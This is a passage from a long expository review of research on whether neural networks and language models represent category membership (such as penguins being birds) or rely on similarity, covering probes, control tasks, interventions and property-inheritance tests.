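It is important to distinguish given similarity, which is fixed before training, from learned similarity, which training changes. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts kernel models, whose features are fixed, with deep networks, which adapt their features to the data. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks can behave like kernel models. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to this theory, explains that one standard kernel of this type depends only on the inputs, not their labels. Under that kernel, assigning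 the labels at random would not change how similar a penguin is to a robin.

Practical networks generally don't behave like this. Lauditi and colleagues derived kernels that adapt to the training data, and these had lower error on benchmark datasets than the fixed kernels. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) proves that a single large training step in a simple two-layer network is enough to make the kernel depend on what the network is learning to predict.

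Guo and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions. One class of points lies on a circle of radius 1, and the other fills a disk inside it with a radius of about 0.89. A point on the circle is therefore about 0.11 from the disk but 2 from the opposite side of the circle. They compared each chosen point's 100 nearest neighbours under different measures and found that the network's kernel came to reflect the classes as training went on.

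Domingos thinks gradient descent produces such changes only by selecting from features that the network's design already makes available, not by discovering new representations. Wherever the features come from, the resulting measure depends on the labels, so the penguin could end up beside the robin.

His argument is more convincing as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found that networks handled simple tasks perfectly but failed at a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, when the inputs differed too much from the training data. A learned similarity that works for robins and penguins may not work for a platypus.

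### Rule-like and exemplar-like generalisation

Experiments can show which features a trained model uses when given a new combination of them. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted a design from psychology to test this in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. For example, colour might determine an object's name, so that green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps", while shape is irrelevant. After training, the learner has to name a green circle.

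| Condition | Training examples | Answer from a simple rule | Answer from comparing all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

The purple circle in the last condition should not change a rule learner's answer, because colour still explains every label. For an exemplar learner, the green circle is now as similar to a fep as to a dax. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measured exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. The cue-conflict condition shows whether the learner picks up one feature more easily than the other.

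The researchers found exemplar bias in several kinds of network. One was a small language network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, where the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". Its accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% in the zero-shot condition but 30.1% under partial exposure. Some of this drop probably reflects how easy the word "film" is to detect, since accuracy was 19.7% under cue conflict. But image networks trained on photographs of faces still showed exemplar bias after the researchers accounted for such differences. One network identified blond men as male 75% of the time when its training data left out blond people who weren't male, and 60% of the time when it included them.

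The study also shows why Domingos's theorem doesn't settle the question. A linear model showed no exemplar bias in a simple version of the task, but it is also a kernel machine, with the dot product of the inputs as its kernel. If green is coded as 1 and purple as −1, and circles as 1 and diamonds as −1, the green circle is (1, 1). Its dot products with the green diamond, the purple diamond and the purple circle are 0, −2 and 0. If the dax (the green diamond) has a weight of 1 and each fep (the two purple shapes) has a weight of −1, the total is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, which means "dax". Comparing the green circle with every example therefore gives the same answer as the colour rule.

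### Information in the weights and in the prompt

A language model can learn a category during training, which stores it in the model's weights, or from examples in its prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared the two in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Each artificial item had two features, and only the first determined its label. The models received the combinations AX, AW and BW, then had to label BX.

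Small transformers that learned these combinations in training always followed the rule and gave BX the label of BW. The researchers also trained transformers to learn new labels from prompts, using tasks that favoured neither strategy. When the three combinations appeared in the prompt, these models gave BX the labels of AX and BW equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

Chan and colleagues then gave prompts with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels to language models trained on ordinary text. A model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-like, while one with 1 billion was essentially exemplar-like. Small transformers also became rule-like in how they used prompts after training on tasks that required a rule. The researchers suggest that language contains enough rule-like structure to have the same effect on large models, but they didn't vary the text the language models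 were trained on.

For information in the weights, Dasgupta and colleagues found exemplar bias, while Chan and colleagues found pure rule-following. The first study used older types of network and mostly natural text and images. The second used transformers and artificial items designed so that neither feature was easier to learn. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

A model can follow a rule in these experiments without representing category membership, because the rule only has to pick out one feature, such as colour. A model that called everything with wings a bird would be following a rule, but it would misclassify bats as birds.

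Later work has made the contrast between weights and prompts less clear. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave large language models the same information either in a prompt or through further training. Overall, the models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt, though further training sometimes worked for facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that further training worked better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and that learning from prompts varied a lot between models.

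*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) supports Chan and colleagues on prompts, since its very small models fell back on memorisation however they received information in context. But it also cites a 2024 study in which transformers about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, solved arithmetic problems by relying on similar cases rather than a rule. So learning from training data doesn't reliably produce rules. If a model learns that a muffelet is a kind of dog, it may use this fact differently depending on whether it learned it in training or from a prompt, but we can't yet predict which would make it rely more on similarity.

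Other recent experiments found both strategies in one network. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), each answer had a long part that followed a common rule and a short random part that the model had to memorise. With larger training sets, the model fitted the long part first. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks sometimes generalised to new random processes for a while, then overfitted to the ones in their training data.

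In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the activations of small transformers that predicted rolls of biased dice. For dice from training, the activations were mixtures of learned vectors, one for each die, weighted by roughly how probable each die was given the rolls so far. For new dice, the models used information in a nearly separate part of the activation space, which appeared only if training had included enough different dice. Although the experiment used dice rather than categories of animals, it shows that a network can recognise familiar cases and also have another method for new ones.

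### Which similarity, and is there anything else?

A single language model can contain many measures of similarity. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words in prompts that asked for different things, including a word's conceptual category and its sensory properties. Across the models they analysed, the prompts moved each word's activation by a different amount and in a different direction, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation. "Penguin" might therefore be closer to "robin" in a prompt about categories than in one about appearance, although they didn't test this. Any claim that a model relies on similarity should specify the layer, the prompt and the measure.

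A similarity measure can group penguins with robins and apart from bats whether or not the model has a separate variable for being a bird. In the invented network above, the first hidden number is nearly such a variable, though it is wrong for the platypus. Another network might have no such number and instead add up evidence from feathers, beaks and nests each time. Both could classify every familiar animal correctly. But if someone changed the first network's number for a robin from 4 to 0, that network would stop classifying the robin as a bird while still recording that robins fly. The second network has no single number that could be changed to produce this result.

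## What evidence would show that a model represents membership?

Two models can classify every familiar animal correctly using different methods. To tell them apart, a researcher needs items that the possible methods would classify differently, which a crossed test provides. The smallest such test has four items: a typical member of the category, an atypical member, a lookalike and something unrelated.

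### Four items and three rules

In this invented example, the similarity to "bird" is 0.9 for a robin, 0.5 for a penguin, 0.7 for a bat and 0.1 for a chair. Let s be this similarity, and let m be 1 for birds and 0 for everything else. Each rule below gives the log-odds that a model calls an item a bird, which is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that it does.

Similarity rule: log-odds = −3.5 + 7s

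Membership rule: log-odds = −2.8 + 5.6m

Mixed rule: log-odds = −3 + 4m + 2s

| Item | Bird? | Similarity | Similarity rule | Membership rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Penguin | Yes | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Bat | No | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Chair | No | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The similarity rule ranks the bat above the penguin. The membership rule treats the robin and the penguin alike and rejects the bat and the chair. The mixed rule sorts all four correctly, but similarity still affects its confidence. All three rules give 0.94 for the robin and 0.06 for the chair, so a test with only those two items can't distinguish the rules, and adding sparrows and tables wouldn't help.

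With all four items, a researcher can calculate the weights from the answers. Under the mixed rule, the log-odds are 2.8 for the robin, 2 for the penguin and −1.6 for the bat. The robin and the penguin differ by 0.4 in similarity and by 0.8 in log-odds, so the weight on similarity is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The penguin's log-odds are 3.6 higher than the bat's, but its lower similarity alone would make them 0.4 lower, so the weight on membership is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.

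This calculation is reliable only if the similarities it uses are close to the model's own. Suppose a model uses the similarity rule, but its own similarity scores are 0.8 for the penguin and 0.3 for the bat. Its probabilities would be 0.89 and 0.20, almost the same as under the mixed rule. A researcher who used the similarities in the table would wrongly conclude that membership had a large weight.

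To reduce this risk, Rodriguez and colleagues used two measures of similarity, one based on how words occur in text and the other on people's odd-one-out choices. For each category, they chose half the non-members from those most similar to it and half from those least similar. The two measures can produce very different lookalikes. By word use, a headlight scores 0.82 for similarity to "vehicle" and a hot-air balloon only 0.59, though people wouldn't mistake a headlight for a vehicle. The researchers chose not to measure similarity in each model's own activations, because every model would then have needed a different set of non-members. Their test therefore can't rule out that penguins are already closer to birds than bees are by a model's own measure of similarity.

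### Atypical members and lookalikes

A model that represents membership should classify both typical and atypical members correctly. It needn't be equally confident about both, since people rate 400 a better even number than 798 while knowing that both are even. A model may also be less confident about rare words. A dunnock, a small brown garden bird, is more typical than a penguin but appears much less often in text. If a model classifies penguins as birds but is less confident about dunnocks, this is probably because its training text contained little about dunnocks.

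The model should also reject lookalikes. If it identified birds only by their similarity to a typical bird, a loose threshold would correctly include penguins and a strict one would correctly exclude bats, but no threshold would do both. The two requirements are therefore informative only when the same model has to meet both with the same wording.

Famous lookalikes make poor test items because a model may have memorised, for example, that bats are mammals and not birds. Obscure lookalikes are better, and invented ones are better still.

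### Inference between levels

A model that represents membership should extend a property of all birds to all robins, but not a property of all robins to all birds. Word frequency can also produce this asymmetry, so the test should include pairs whose more general word is rarer, such as "dog" and "mammal". A model that favours common words would then err in a predictable direction.

A model's answers should also agree across levels and across wordings. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) describes two studies of BERT, a 2018 language model, that show why wording matters. Ettinger found that BERT reliably completed sentences with a noun's parent category. Ravichander and colleagues then found that its answers often changed when the context changed slightly, which suggests that it may have memorised word pairs.

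Agreement across levels is hard to interpret on its own. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) cites Lin and Ng, who trained a classifier on BERT's activations. When the classifier correctly recognised two links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, it also recognised the long link from robin to animal about 80% of the time. But a classifier that judged each pair separately and was right 80% of the time would produce the same figure. The figure should therefore be compared with cases in which the classifier got one of the short links wrong. If it recognises the long link just as often in those cases, it isn't relying on the short ones.

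Cao and colleagues also object that the training data in such studies included long links, such as "robin, animal", as well as direct ones. A classifier trained on that pair doesn't need to infer that a robin is an animal. They recommend training only on direct links and testing on the long ones.

### Exceptions and new members

A trained model that represents membership should be able to handle an exception without losing the rest of the category's properties, as Quillian's model of memory did for the ostrich. Everyday exceptions don't test this well, because a model may have memorised that penguins can't fly. A model that relied only on similarity would also be less likely to predict that penguins fly, since they don't resemble typical birds.

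A more revealing test makes an exception for a typical member. Suppose we tell a model that all birds except robins have the T9 hormone. If the model uses membership, it should conclude that sparrows and penguins have the hormone, that robins don't, and that robins still have feathers. If it relies on similarity, it should extend the exception to sparrows, because they resemble robins. Passing this test shows that the model can apply a stated rule to birds it already knows, but not that it would use membership without being given a rule.

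The remaining behavioural test introduces a new member only by stating its kind, as with the muffelet, a new kind of dog. The researcher can add a description that conflicts with the stated kind: "A fendle is a kind of bird. It has fur and large ears, and it sleeps upside down." The researcher then asks the model whether fendles hatch from eggs. The description fits a bat, so only the first sentence supports "yes".

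The word "bird" might produce that answer by association alone. To check, the researcher can keep the description and change the first sentence to "A fendle is an animal that lives near birds" or "A bird is a kind of fendle". The second uses the same words as the original sentence but reverses the relation. If the model is equally confident about the eggs in all three versions, it is responding to the word "bird" rather than to the statement of membership.

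A model that passes this test has used information about membership given in its prompt. It may still treat robins and penguins differently, because it learned about them in training, and Chan and colleagues found that transformers can generalise in one way from information in a prompt and in another from information learned in training.

### Reading membership from activations

Testing a probe for "bird" on penguins and bats can separate membership from similarity, but only for one category. A probe that captures the relation "is a kind of" should also work on branches of the taxonomy it was not trained on.

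Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, built a readout of this type. Given a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", a language model turns its activation for "Osaka" into one for "Japan". They approximated this step with a linear map, which multiplies the first activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They then ran the map backwards from each parent, such as Japan, to get a direction among the activations of its children. They assigned each new item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation.

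The map isn't tied to one parent, so it could be learned from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. Places are parts of larger places, not kinds of them, but the study also included organisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, the readout chose an organism's correct parent 72% of the time. Using the average activation of each parent's children as the direction gave 44%.

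That average is a prototype in the psychologists' sense, so the readout captured information that a simple prototype misses. But the readout still compares each item with one vector per parent, which Sakata and colleagues themselves liken to a prototype. One of their examples shows why testing ordinary items isn't enough. The readout correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales and dolphins, but at the next level it classified it as a "fish" instead of a "mammal". Resemblance would produce this mistake, but a consistent taxonomy would prevent it, since all cetaceans are mammals.

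### Changing the parent category

A readout can't show whether the model uses the information, so a convincing case also needs an intervention. For a category, the researcher has to predict that the intervention will change the parent category and the properties that come with it, and leave everything else the same.

The table shows why all three matter. Each column lists a different change to the activation for "bat" and the answers it should produce.

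| Question | Change that only promotes the word "bird" | Change from mammal to bird | Change that turns the bat into a robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of animal is a bat? | Bird | Bird | Bird |
| Do bats lay eggs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are bats active at night? | Yes | Yes | No |

Many interventions test only the first row. Sakata and colleagues, for example, counted a change as successful if it made "Germany" more probable than "France" after "Paris is part of".

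Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, also checked whether making a model favour animals over plants changes which type of animal it favours. They added a direction for "animal" as opposed to "plant" to the final activation of Gemma-2B, a small language model. This raised the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an animal word and a plant word by 5.1 on average. For a reptile word and a mammal word, the average change was only −0.06, though individual pairs varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The researchers made this change just before the output, where it shifts each word's score by the same amount in every context, so the test can't show whether a model would draw new conclusions from a changed category.

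*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed scores for both the intended change and the side effects. While a model reads "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should become "Asia". The same replacement should leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak". The cause score is the proportion of prompts in which the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same.

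The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, which can hide a failure. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. One that completely replaces Paris with Tokyo has a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Both average 0.5, so researchers have to report the two scores separately.

Isolation also needs a different definition when properties depend on each other. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia, but the isolation score counts that change as a side effect. If the score covers five other attributes, a model that correctly updated only the continent would lose a fifth of its isolation score. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses the same scoring method, gives the example of moving Paris to Japan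 while its language remains French. That is a reasonable goal for separating two facts about a city, but if an intervention turned a bat into a bird, unchanged answers about eggs and feathers would be evidence against inheritance.

### Classifiers that learn which words are parents

Researchers often test for taxonomic knowledge by training a classifier to tell true pairs of words, such as "robin, bird", from false ones. In 2015, Levy and colleagues found that such classifiers had learned which words usually name categories instead of how the two words in a pair are related. If "animal" is nearly always the second word of a true pair in training, a classifier can do well by accepting every pair that ends in "animal", even false ones such as "chair, animal".

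For one common design, this failure is unavoidable. The classifier joins the vectors x and y of the two words end to end and gives the pair a linear score:

score(x, y) = u · x + v · y + b

where u and v are learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes". Each word adds its own amount regardless of the other, so

score(robin, bird) + score(trout, fish) = score(robin, fish) + score(trout, bird)

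If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so the right side is positive too and the classifier must accept at least one of the false pairs. Cao and colleagues discuss another score, xᵀWy, in which the matrix W lets each entry of one vector interact with each entry of the other. A classifier that uses this score can accept both true pairs and reject both false ones.

A classifier can score better by memorising words, so the test also needs mismatched pairs such as "robin, fish" and words that never appeared in training. According to Cao and colleagues, Ravichander's team found that a probe of BERT was over 90% accurate on pairs whose narrower word it had seen in training. When both words were new, its accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance.

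### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

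They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a task that sorts words into 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can also learn nearly any set of random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing results on real and random labels can also change which layer looks more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

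To check whether a probe is memorising labels for individual names, a researcher could label each animal name "bird" or "not bird" at random and see whether the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones. This check is useful when the same names occur in training and testing. No probe can predict random labels for new names better than chance, so testing on new names already rules out this type of memorisation.

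*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents control tasks, which use random labels, as the baseline for probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks are too unlike language, since the best model for a control task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, though the study's other results suggested otherwise. The researchers questioned the assumption that success with random labels must come from the probe alone. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

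### Shuffling, invented hierarchies and untrained networks

A random-label control is stricter when the labels are shuffled only among items that share a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict when copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which made position equally useful to the real and control probes. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls.

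The same method would work for similarity. A researcher could group items by their similarity to "bird" and shuffle the labels "bird" and "not bird" within each group. This would not reduce the accuracy of a probe that detects only similarity, but it would reduce the accuracy of one that detects membership.

Shuffling can also show that a pattern comes from the method of analysis. Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category from some of its words and found that the remaining words also scored as members. When they shuffled the words' own vectors among the words, the remaining words no longer did. But the vectors for parent and child categories were still similar after shuffling, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

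Average vectors for two categories can be similar just because their word lists overlap. If 100 animal words are given random vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and 50 of the words name mammals, the average animal vector and the average mammal vector have a cosine of 0.71, although the vectors contain no information about animals. The overlap can also produce some of the right angles that researchers have taken as signs of a hierarchy. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with separately chosen samples of words for each category.

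Researchers can also use invented hierarchies to check whether their analysis is creating the order they see. A clustering program arranges any list of vectors in a tree, even a random one. A researcher can declare that robins, chairs and Tuesdays are "blickets" and that blickets are "wugs", then run the same analysis on these groups. If the result looks as orderly as it did for birds and animals, the order came from the analysis.

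An untrained network has the same design as the trained model but random weights, so it can't have learned that robins are birds. Probes may still succeed on it, because its activations carry information about which word came in. Interventions should also be tested on an untrained network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then check whether changing a step has the predicted effect. When the match could be as complicated as necessary, the predictions were correct 100% of the time for language models with random weights on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such unrestricted methods can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the match to linear maps avoids this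 problem, but it may miss information that a network stores in another form.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested their own interventions by replacing the answers "Yes" and "No" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". Their method was less accurate on this arbitrary task than on the real one, so its success on the real task didn't come only from its ability to learn new outputs.

### A sufficient combination

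No single test is enough to show that a model represents membership, because each result could have a simpler explanation. A model can answer correctly about penguins and bats by relying on memorised sentences. A probe can detect membership information that has no effect on the model's answers, and an intervention can make a model more likely to say "bird" without changing what it infers.

A convincing study would use invented animals like the fendle, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. The researcher would vary what each animal is said to be independently of how it is described, then estimate how much weight the model gives membership under several measures of similarity. Invented animals also help with another problem, which is that some measure of similarity can imitate any classification. Calling a fendle a bird doesn't change its fur or ears, so if that statement alone moves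 the model's activation for the fendle closer to its activations for birds, the resulting similarity contains information about membership.

The researcher would then look for the same information inside the model. Rodriguez and colleagues located part of an activation using only similar members and dissimilar non-members, for which both explanations predict the same result, then tested it on dissimilar members and similar non-members. A component that carries membership should keep working on these new cases, while one that carries similarity should fail. If the component carries membership, changing it should also alter the model's predictions about eggs and feathers but not about size or sleeping habits, including on branches that the researcher hadn't used to find it. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels.

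Positive results on all of these tests would be strong evidence that the model represents membership, even if similarity also affected its confidence, as in the mixed rule. Negative results would be harder to interpret. A model that called fendles mammals in every version of the prompt would not be using the statement of membership. But a failed search for a "bird" direction might only mean that the model represents birds in a form the method can't find.

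## Do language models pass properties down by membership or by similarity?

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) ran a simple version of the fendle test on 22 language models. It told each model what kind of animal an invented "wug" was, as in "A wug is a robin", and measured the probability the model gave to "a wug can fly". The model was correct if this probability was higher than when the wug was a penguin. In a harder version, the text also mentioned a second invented animal, a dax, and the model had to give "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax.

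| Text before "can fly" | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| A robin | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug | 47.2% |

The models' success in the second row may not be inheritance, because they were also correct on 41.3% of the wug items where they had got the plain sentence about the known animal wrong. They couldn't have inherited those properties from knowledge they didn't show. The distractor in the last row lowered accuracy most in larger models that read from left to right. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, fell as much as 26.2 points below chance, so it usually gave the property to the dax, the animal mentioned last.

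These mistakes show that many models of that period didn't reliably use a statement of membership even when it was in the prompt. Similarity between the animals doesn't explain the mistakes, since the text never describes the wug or the dax. Misra found the same lack of robustness across 31 models. COMPS didn't test people, who might also get confused. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar patterns of error in 142 people and 46 language models, but on a different type of task, causal reasoning.

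### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

COMPS tested models without the instructions or worked examples that people in an experiment would normally get. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) added both to the version with distractors and tested 12 models with up to 13 billion weights. Most models did about as well on invented animals as on known ones after up to six examples, but they performed at chance with instructions alone.

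Examples can also teach a shortcut. If the correct animal comes first in all six examples, a model can succeed by always choosing the first animal. The researchers therefore tested each model on some items where the shortcut worked and others where it failed. They also reworded the task as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", so that the model had to choose between the two invented names. Several models then followed the shortcut and did worse than chance on the items where it failed.

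The four instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow instructions, stayed above chance in both versions. But one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, preferred the first animal even when every example favoured the second. A model can therefore seem to inherit properties in one wording but rely on word order in another.

### Garden tools and spears

Rodriguez and colleagues tested real categories with invented properties, so that models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The score for each question was

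score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as its next output. A score above 0.5 counts as "yes".

The questions covered 44 parent categories, such as food, birds and jewellery, and 1,281 narrower ones. The researchers built two sets of 4,032 pairs, one for each of their similarity measures, word use and odd-one-out choices. In each set, 2,016 pairs matched a parent category with a true member and 2,016 matched one with a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the parent. The four instruction-tuned models had between 2 and 9 billion weights.

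These are some of the answers from the largest, Gemma 2 9B:

| Parent category | Item | Member? | Similarity to parent | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Garden tool | Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Garden tool | Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Garden tool | Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Sea animal | Whale | Yes | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Sea animal | Coral | Yes | 0.70 | 0.74 |
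| Sea animal | Aquarium | No | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Sea animal | Rack | No | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The garden tool comparisons use the odd-one-out measure of similarity, and the sea animal comparisons use the word-use measure. The hose scores higher than the spear although it is less similar to garden tools, and coral scores higher than the aquarium although it is less similar to sea animals. Similarity on these measures can't explain either result. But a pure membership rule can't explain why the shovel scores higher than the hose, or why the model leans towards "yes" for the spear.

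The averages show much the same pattern. Models generally scored members above 0.5 and non-members below it, but gave higher scores to the more similar items within each group. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average for similar non-members was above 0.5 on the odd-one-out measure. The overall pattern is close to the mixed rule, in which membership and similarity both raise the probability of "yes".

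When the premise and the question named different properties, as in "birds are daxable" and "robins have feps", the models correctly preferred "no" 83% to 98% of the time, so they weren't just answering "yes" to related words.

### What a model could score by similarity alone

Overall, the models answered 84% to 90% of the word-use pairs correctly and 79% to 85% of the odd-one-out pairs. Chance is 50%, but that is too low a standard because half of the non-members are as different from the parent category as ham is from a garden tool, and a model could reject those without knowing anything about membership.

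We can calculate a better standard from the sizes of the study's test sets. For each parent category, the researchers labeled the more similar half of the items "high similarity" and the rest "low similarity". Membership and similarity agree when a member has high similarity or a non-member has low similarity. This was true of 536 of the 1,018 test pairs (53%) for the word-use measure and 671 (66%) for the odd-one-out measure.

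Suppose a model uses one similarity cut-off for each parent category. If the cut-off is in the low half, the model can at best accept every member and reject every non-member in the low half. For the word-use pairs, members are 50% of all pairs and these non-members are 26% (half of 53%), so the maximum accuracy is 76%. A cut-off in the high half has the same maximum. For the odd-one-out pairs, the maximum is 83%.

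All four models exceeded the limit of 76%, which is good evidence that similarity in word use doesn't explain their answers. Only Gemma 2 9B exceeded the limit of 83%, by two points. The other three models' accuracy on the odd-one-out pairs doesn't rule out reliance on similarity, although few real similarity rules would reach 83%.

### How much of the correlation is membership?

The models' scores also rose with similarity, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-use measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the odd-one-out measure. Members tend to be more similar to their parent category than non-members are, so a model that used only membership would also produce some correlation with similarity. The odd-one-out correlations are therefore weaker evidence of reliance on resemblance than they appear.

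A rough calculation from the same test sets suggests that such a model would have a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 on the odd-one-out measure, depending on how the items are spread within the high and low halves, and between 0.05 and 0.25 on the word-use measure. Membership could therefore account for around half of the larger correlation, and the two measures may differ less in their real effect than in their raw correlations.

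The odd-one-out measure has another built-in link to membership. It had no vectors for parent categories, so the researchers made each one by averaging its members' vectors. The average for "bird" therefore includes the penguin's vector but not the bat's. If a category had 15 members whose vectors all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the members would have nothing in common, but each would still have a cosine of 1/√15, or 0.26, with their average. An outsider at right angles to all of them would have a cosine of 0. With 291 members, as in this study's food category, the boost would be only 0.06.

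Real animals have much more in common than these imaginary items, so the averaging probably explains only a small part of the correlation. A fairer measure would be the correlation among members only, leaving each item out of its own category's average. The higher scores for similar items within each group show that resemblance matters, but the overall correlation overstates how much.

### Swapping part of an activation

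Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the models represent whether one noun is a kind of the other. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which tests whether a network follows a proposed series of steps, called a causal graph. Here, the graph includes a yes-or-no step, "B is a kind of A", which determines whether B inherits A's property.

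The answer to a prompt about birds and orchids is "no", while the answer to one about birds and robins is "yes". If part of the activation records the result of the step, copying only that part from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt should change the orchid prompt's answer to "yes".

The difficulty is knowing which part to copy, because the information may be spread over many numbers. The method therefore rotates the activation first, which is like measuring the same point from a different set of axes. In an invented example with two numbers, the rotation is

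u = 0.6x + 0.8y

v = −0.8x + 0.6y

Suppose u records membership and v records something else.

| Activation | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid prompt | −11 | 2 | −5 | 10 |
| Robin prompt | 7 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Orchid prompt after copying u | −5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Rotating back gives −5 and 10, which the model uses in place of −11 and 2. Copying x directly from the robin prompt would have changed v as well as u.

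Gradient descent is used to learn the rotation. It starts with a random rotation and adjusts it so that swaps between pairs of prompts give the answers the graph predicts as often as possible. The language model's weights don't change. A version in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also learns how many of the rotated numbers to swap. Rodriguez and colleagues trained this version on 3,000 questions, then measured how often swaps on other questions gave the predicted answer.

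Swaps worked well at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B, but poorly at the first noun. This makes sense because these models process text from left to right, and "birds" comes before "robins" or "orchids".

A successful swap can have more than one explanation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes, such as "taxi" to "car". They found a part of the activation that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, and swapping it gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. But a second rotation split this part almost perfectly into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, so it encoded the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check would show whether the part that Rodriguez and colleagues found encodes "is a kind of" or just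 "bird" and "robin".

A swap can also mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed. The output then changes as predicted even though the swapped part had no role in the original answer.

### Entangled features or ordinary mistakes?

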